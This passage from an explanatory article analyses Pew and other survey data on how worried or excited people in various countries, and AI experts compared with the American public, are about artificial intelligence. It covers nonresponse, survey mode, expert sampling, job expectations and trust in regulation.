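Nonresponse makes the ranking even less certain. The next table excludes people who gave no answer and recalculates the shares for everyone else. The no-answer column is 100% minus the three published percentages, so rounding can make it wrong by a point or so.

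| Country | Survey mode | Mainly concerned | No answer | Mainly concerned, of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly online | 50% | 2% | 51% |
| Italy | Phone | 50% | 1% | 51% |
| Brazil | Face to face | 48% | 5% | 51% |
| Australia | Mostly online | 49% | 0% | 49% |
| Greece | Phone | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Canada | Phone | 45% | 1% | 45% |
| Nigeria | Face to face | 24% | 20% | 30% |
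| India | Face to face | 19% | 26% | 26% |
| South Korea | Phone | 16% | 1% | 16% |

Brazil now ties with the United States and Italy. The gap between Americans and Indians shrinks from 31 points to 25. Even if every Indian who gave no answer were worried, concern there would be 45%, still below the American figure. South Korea's figure hardly changes because nearly everyone there answered. Nonresponse therefore makes some countries look less worried than they are, but accounting for it doesn't move a country from low concern to high.

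Nonresponse depends partly on survey mode. Between 1% and 6% gave no answer in the countries where Pew interviewed people by phone, and between 5% and 26% where it interviewed them face to face. People can tell an interviewer "I don't know", but Americans, who answered online, could only skip the question. Mode probably isn't the only reason, since people in most of the face-to-face countries had also heard less about AI. Still, the American figure for concern might well be lower with a "not sure" option. When Pew offered one in February 2026, 13% chose it when asked about AI's effect on society and 19% when asked about its effect on themselves.

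Survey mode could also affect the answers people do give. People are often a little more positive with an interviewer than on a screen. Over the phone, they may also favour the last answer they hear, which in the American version of the question is always "equally both". If interviewers abroad read the answers in the same order, phone surveys would find somewhat less concern than online ones. The only two countries where most people answered online ranked first and third out of 25 in concern, which is suspicious.

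The global survey can't be used to measure how much answering online rather than by phone affects reported concern, because Pew used one main mode in each country. Even a small effect would change the order at the top. If answering online added five points to American concern, the figure comparable with phone surveys would be 45%, level with Canada and behind Italy, Brazil and Greece. It would take an effect of 15 points to bring Americans down to about the level of the French, which seems too much for mode alone. Phone surveys can also find high concern, as in Italy, where the figure was 50%. Americans were also clearly negative in Quinnipiac's telephone poll, but its question was different, so the size of the mode effect can't be calculated from it.

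The ranking also differs by age group. Poushter and colleagues found that 54% of Americans aged 50 and over were mainly concerned in 2025, a lower share than in Brazil (60%), Greece (59%), Italy (58%) and Australia (57%). Among people aged 35 to 49, Brazilians were ahead of Americans by 52% to 48%. Americans came first only among adults under 35, where 47% were mainly concerned, compared with 42% in Australia and 34% in Italy. Older adults in Brazil, Greece and Italy were also less likely than young ones to answer, so leaving out nonresponse would tend to put them further ahead of older Americans. The United States was unusual in 2025 for how concerned its young adults were, and they have become more concerned since.

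Where the US ranks also depends on which countries Pew surveyed. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used 2024 data from 29 countries and found the most concern in the Philippines, which Pew's 2025 survey did not cover. Filipinos were the most concerned about all three subjects in the study: AI taking over jobs, riding in a driverless car and having an operation performed by a robot. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to the average on robotic surgery. These questions are narrower than Pew's, and a person can refuse to ride in a driverless car without being worried about AI in general. Still, the results make it hard to say that Americans are the most concerned in the world.

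Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes. The rest was between people living in the same country, so even a large gap between two national averages is a poor guide to what any particular American or South Korean thinks.

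## American adults and AI experts compared

AI experts are much more positive about AI than the American public. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked both groups many of the same questions in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among experts, 47% were mainly excited about AI and 15% were mainly concerned, compared with 11% and 51% of the public.

For the public's views, Pew surveyed 5,410 members of its American panel from 12 to 18 August 2024. Experts were harder to find, and Pew's method of finding them limits how far their answers apply to the whole field.

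### How Pew found the experts

There is no ready-made list of AI experts in the United States, so Pew built one, starting with 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024. These included large research meetings such as NeurIPS, trade events, and meetings about ethics, law, finance, health care and government. Pew also included groups that meet alongside NeurIPS, such as Women in ML and Black in AI, to reach people who are underrepresented in the field.

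Pew's researchers then listed everyone who had presented at these conferences or published in their proceedings. They removed people whose employer or email address showed that they lived abroad, and looked up unclear cases online. That left 8,377 people, and the researchers found email addresses for 7,933.

The first 600 invitations, sent in August, produced very few completed surveys. Pew waited for the autumn term, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card by offering it to half of a batch of 400 people. It then offered the card to everyone and sent three reminders. Respondents had to confirm that their work or research related to AI and that they lived in the United States. By the end of October, 1,013 people had completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

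This method excluded anyone who works on AI but hadn't appeared at one of those conferences, which probably includes many engineers at companies. Two thirds of the respondents worked at universities and 21% at private companies. Three quarters were men, half were Asian, and 2% were Black. Students made up 40%, and about a third of respondents had worked on or studied AI for ten years or more. "Expert" is therefore a broad term here, and a doctoral student with one conference paper could count as much as the head of a laboratory.

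Nobody knows the exact make-up of the AI field, so Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers as it does the public's. Brian Kennedy, one of the study's authors, said in Pew's *Q&A* about it that the answers represent only the experts who responded. Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, but this covers only random sampling error. Who chose to answer matters more, because 88% of the people on the list did not take part.

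Even so, the low response rate can't plausibly explain the whole gap in excitement, though it makes the gap's size much less certain than its existence. If only 11% of everyone on Pew's list were mainly excited, as in the general public, the share would have to be about 6% among those who didn't respond, compared with 47% among those who did.

Pew also held half-hour interviews with 30 of the experts, choosing roughly equal numbers of men and women and of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. The interviews help explain why people hold a view but not how common it is. One interviewee guessed that AI was creating perhaps ten jobs for every thousand it took away, though just over half of the experts surveyed expected it to add jobs overall or make little difference.

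### The gap in expectations

The two groups disagreed on almost every question about whether AI would do good.

| | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Negative effect on the US over 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| More likely to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More likely to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Good effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
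| Good effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Good effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Good effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| Very or extremely likely to make people happier | 22% | 6% |

A third of American adults were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of the experts. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, likened these unsure adults to undecided voters in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Among those who took a side, 84% of the experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit, so leaving out the unsure barely narrows the gap.

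Yam also pointed out that the experts work in the field they are judging. People who think AI is harmful may never enter the field, or may leave it. This matters most for the question about personal benefit, since many of the experts make their living from AI or hope to.

The experts were also younger than the public, more often male and much more often Asian. Among Americans in general, younger people, men and Asian people are all more excited about AI. If the public had the experts' mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups, the excited share would rise from 11% to about 24%, roughly half the experts' figure. This estimate adds up the separate effects of age, sex and ethnicity from Pew's published tables. It is rough because the three overlap and it leaves out education, but it suggests that much of the gap has other causes.

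Experience may partly explain the difference between the experts' views and the public's. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among chatbot users, 61% of experts had found them very or extremely helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Hearing a lot about AI doesn't seem to be enough, since only 15% of Americans who had heard a lot were mainly excited about it in 2023. The experts probably understand better what AI can do, but they also have more to gain from it, and the survey results don't show how much each matters.

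### Which jobs AI would take

Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more. The experts were divided, with 39% expecting fewer jobs, 19% more and 33% little difference. Pew also found that 56% of the public were very or extremely concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts.

The experts' optimism didn't come from thinking that existing jobs were safe. For some occupations they were as pessimistic as the public, or more so:

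| Expect fewer jobs for | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Journalists | 60% | 59% |
| Software engineers | 50% | 48% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Musicians | 35% | 45% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |
| Medical doctors | 18% | 28% |

Only about 500 experts answered about each job, so differences of a few points mean little. The difference for truck drivers is far too large to be chance, and it fits with experts' higher opinion of AI's driving. In 2024, half of the experts thought that AI could already drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 19% of the public. Many experts evidently expected AI to eliminate some kinds of work but create enough jobs elsewhere to make up for it, while most of the public did not expect enough new jobs to make up for the losses.

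### Differences among the experts

Women were less enthusiastic than men in both groups. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were mainly excited, compared with 15% of men and 7% of women in the public. McClain and colleagues describe the gaps between men and women as wider among the experts. The gap in excitement is wider in percentage points, but in both groups men were roughly twice as likely as women to be excited. The gap in concern is wider by both measures. Among the experts, 24% of women and 11% of men were mainly concerned, compared with 55% of women and 46% of men in the public.

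Male experts were also much more likely than female experts to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% to 36%). Half of the men thought that the people who design AI take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of the women.

If the experts had included equal numbers of men and women, about 42% would have been mainly excited instead of 47%. Experts would still have been more excited than the public, since even the female experts were twice as likely to be excited as American men. Age made little difference, so the large number of students probably didn't affect the result much.

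Experts at companies were somewhat more excited than those at universities (54% to 45%), a difference that was barely statistically significant. They differed more on whether US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 39% of company experts. Company experts may know more about what their employers do, or they may be more loyal to them.

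### Where the experts and the public agreed

Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) said they would like more control over how AI was used in their lives. Experts were more likely to be comfortable with the control they had (38%, compared with 19% of the public), while the public was more likely to be unsure (26%, compared with 4% of experts).

Pew also asked whether people were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or not go far enough. Most experts (56%) and most of the public (58%) were more concerned that it would not go far enough, while 28% of experts and 21% of the public worried more about too much regulation. Pew's tables show that 16% of experts and 21% of the public were unsure, though one passage in the report swaps these two figures.

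Most experts and most of the public also had little or no confidence in the US government and companies to handle AI well. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", and 53% of the experts and 62% of the public answered "not too much" or "none". For US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", the figures were 55% and 59%. The experts' figure for companies depends on who was in the sample, however, and would have been about half with equal numbers of experts from universities and companies.

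Many experts were concerned about AI despite their excitement. Seven in ten were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. But the public was more worried about AI weakening connections between people (57% to 37%) and more likely to think it would cause major harm to humans (35% to 20%).

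### The experts beside the publics of 25 countries

Pew asked the experts its usual concerned-or-excited question, so their answers can be compared with the 2025 results from other countries. No public in that survey was as excited as the American experts. Israel had the highest share of excited adults, at 29%, or about 35% of those who gave an answer. The experts were about as rarely concerned (15%) as South Koreans (16%), but most South Koreans, unlike the experts, chose "equally both".

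Young Israelis come much closer to the experts in their enthusiasm for AI. Poushter and colleagues found that 46% of Israelis under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over.

In 2024, the excited share was 36 points higher among the experts than among the American public. That gap is wider than the one between any two of the 25 publics surveyed in 2025, where the excited share ranged from 9% in Canada to 29% in Israel.

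The surveys were done in different years, but this probably matters little for the United States, where the public's answers hardly changed between the two. Survey mode is unlikely to explain why a larger share of experts than of Israelis were mainly excited, since speaking to an interviewer would, if anything, have made the Israelis' answers more positive. Nonresponse is a bigger problem. If 27% of the experts who didn't take part were mainly excited, the share among all the experts on Pew's list would be 29%, the same as in Israel.

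Pew surveyed only experts living in the United States so that it could compare them directly with the American public. Researchers in other countries, such as Israel or South Korea, might be more or less excited about AI, so the results can't show whether experts are more enthusiastic than the public everywhere or whether the American gap is unusually wide.

### Confidence in government and companies since 2024

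Of the Americans surveyed, 62% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 29% had at least "some" confidence. This may seem inconsistent with the global report, for which Pew surveyed Americans only seven months later, in March 2025. In that survey, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 47% had little or no trust. The share who were unsure was 9% both times.

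In 2024 Pew asked about confidence in "the U.S. government", while in 2025 it asked about trust in "countries and organizations", including the United States. People may think better of their country than of its government. Respondents in 2025 also rated the United States alongside China, which only 13% of Americans trusted, and the comparison could have made the United States look better. The 2024 question offered three answers above "not too much" ("a great deal", "quite a bit" and "some"), while the 2025 question offered two ("a lot" and "some").

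Most of the difference probably comes from the questions, not from Donald Trump becoming president between the two surveys. When Gottfried and colleagues repeated the confidence question in February 2026, with Trump still in office, 67% had little or no confidence. Pew therefore found distrust well above 47% with the confidence question both before and after the March 2025 survey. The change of government could explain most of the gap only if trust rose and then fell again within a year.

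The rise from 62% to 67% is better evidence of a change in opinion, because Pew asked about the same thing each time. Opinion moved more within the parties, counting people who lean towards them, than it did overall.

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% |
| – Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| – Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% |
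| – Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| – Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Democrats predictably lost confidence in the government once a Republican led it. But the parties also moved apart in their views of companies, even though control of the companies had not changed. People may now associate the AI companies with the Trump administration, or Republicans may have become more relaxed about AI in general, as their falling concern suggests.

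Pew doesn't appear to have surveyed experts again. The 2026 survey covered only the public, so the experts' answers date from before the 2024 election, when AI was much less capable. Experts may since have lost confidence in the government too, or changed their minds about which jobs are at risk. Comparing their 2024 answers with the public's 2026 answers would mix differences between the groups with changes over those two years.
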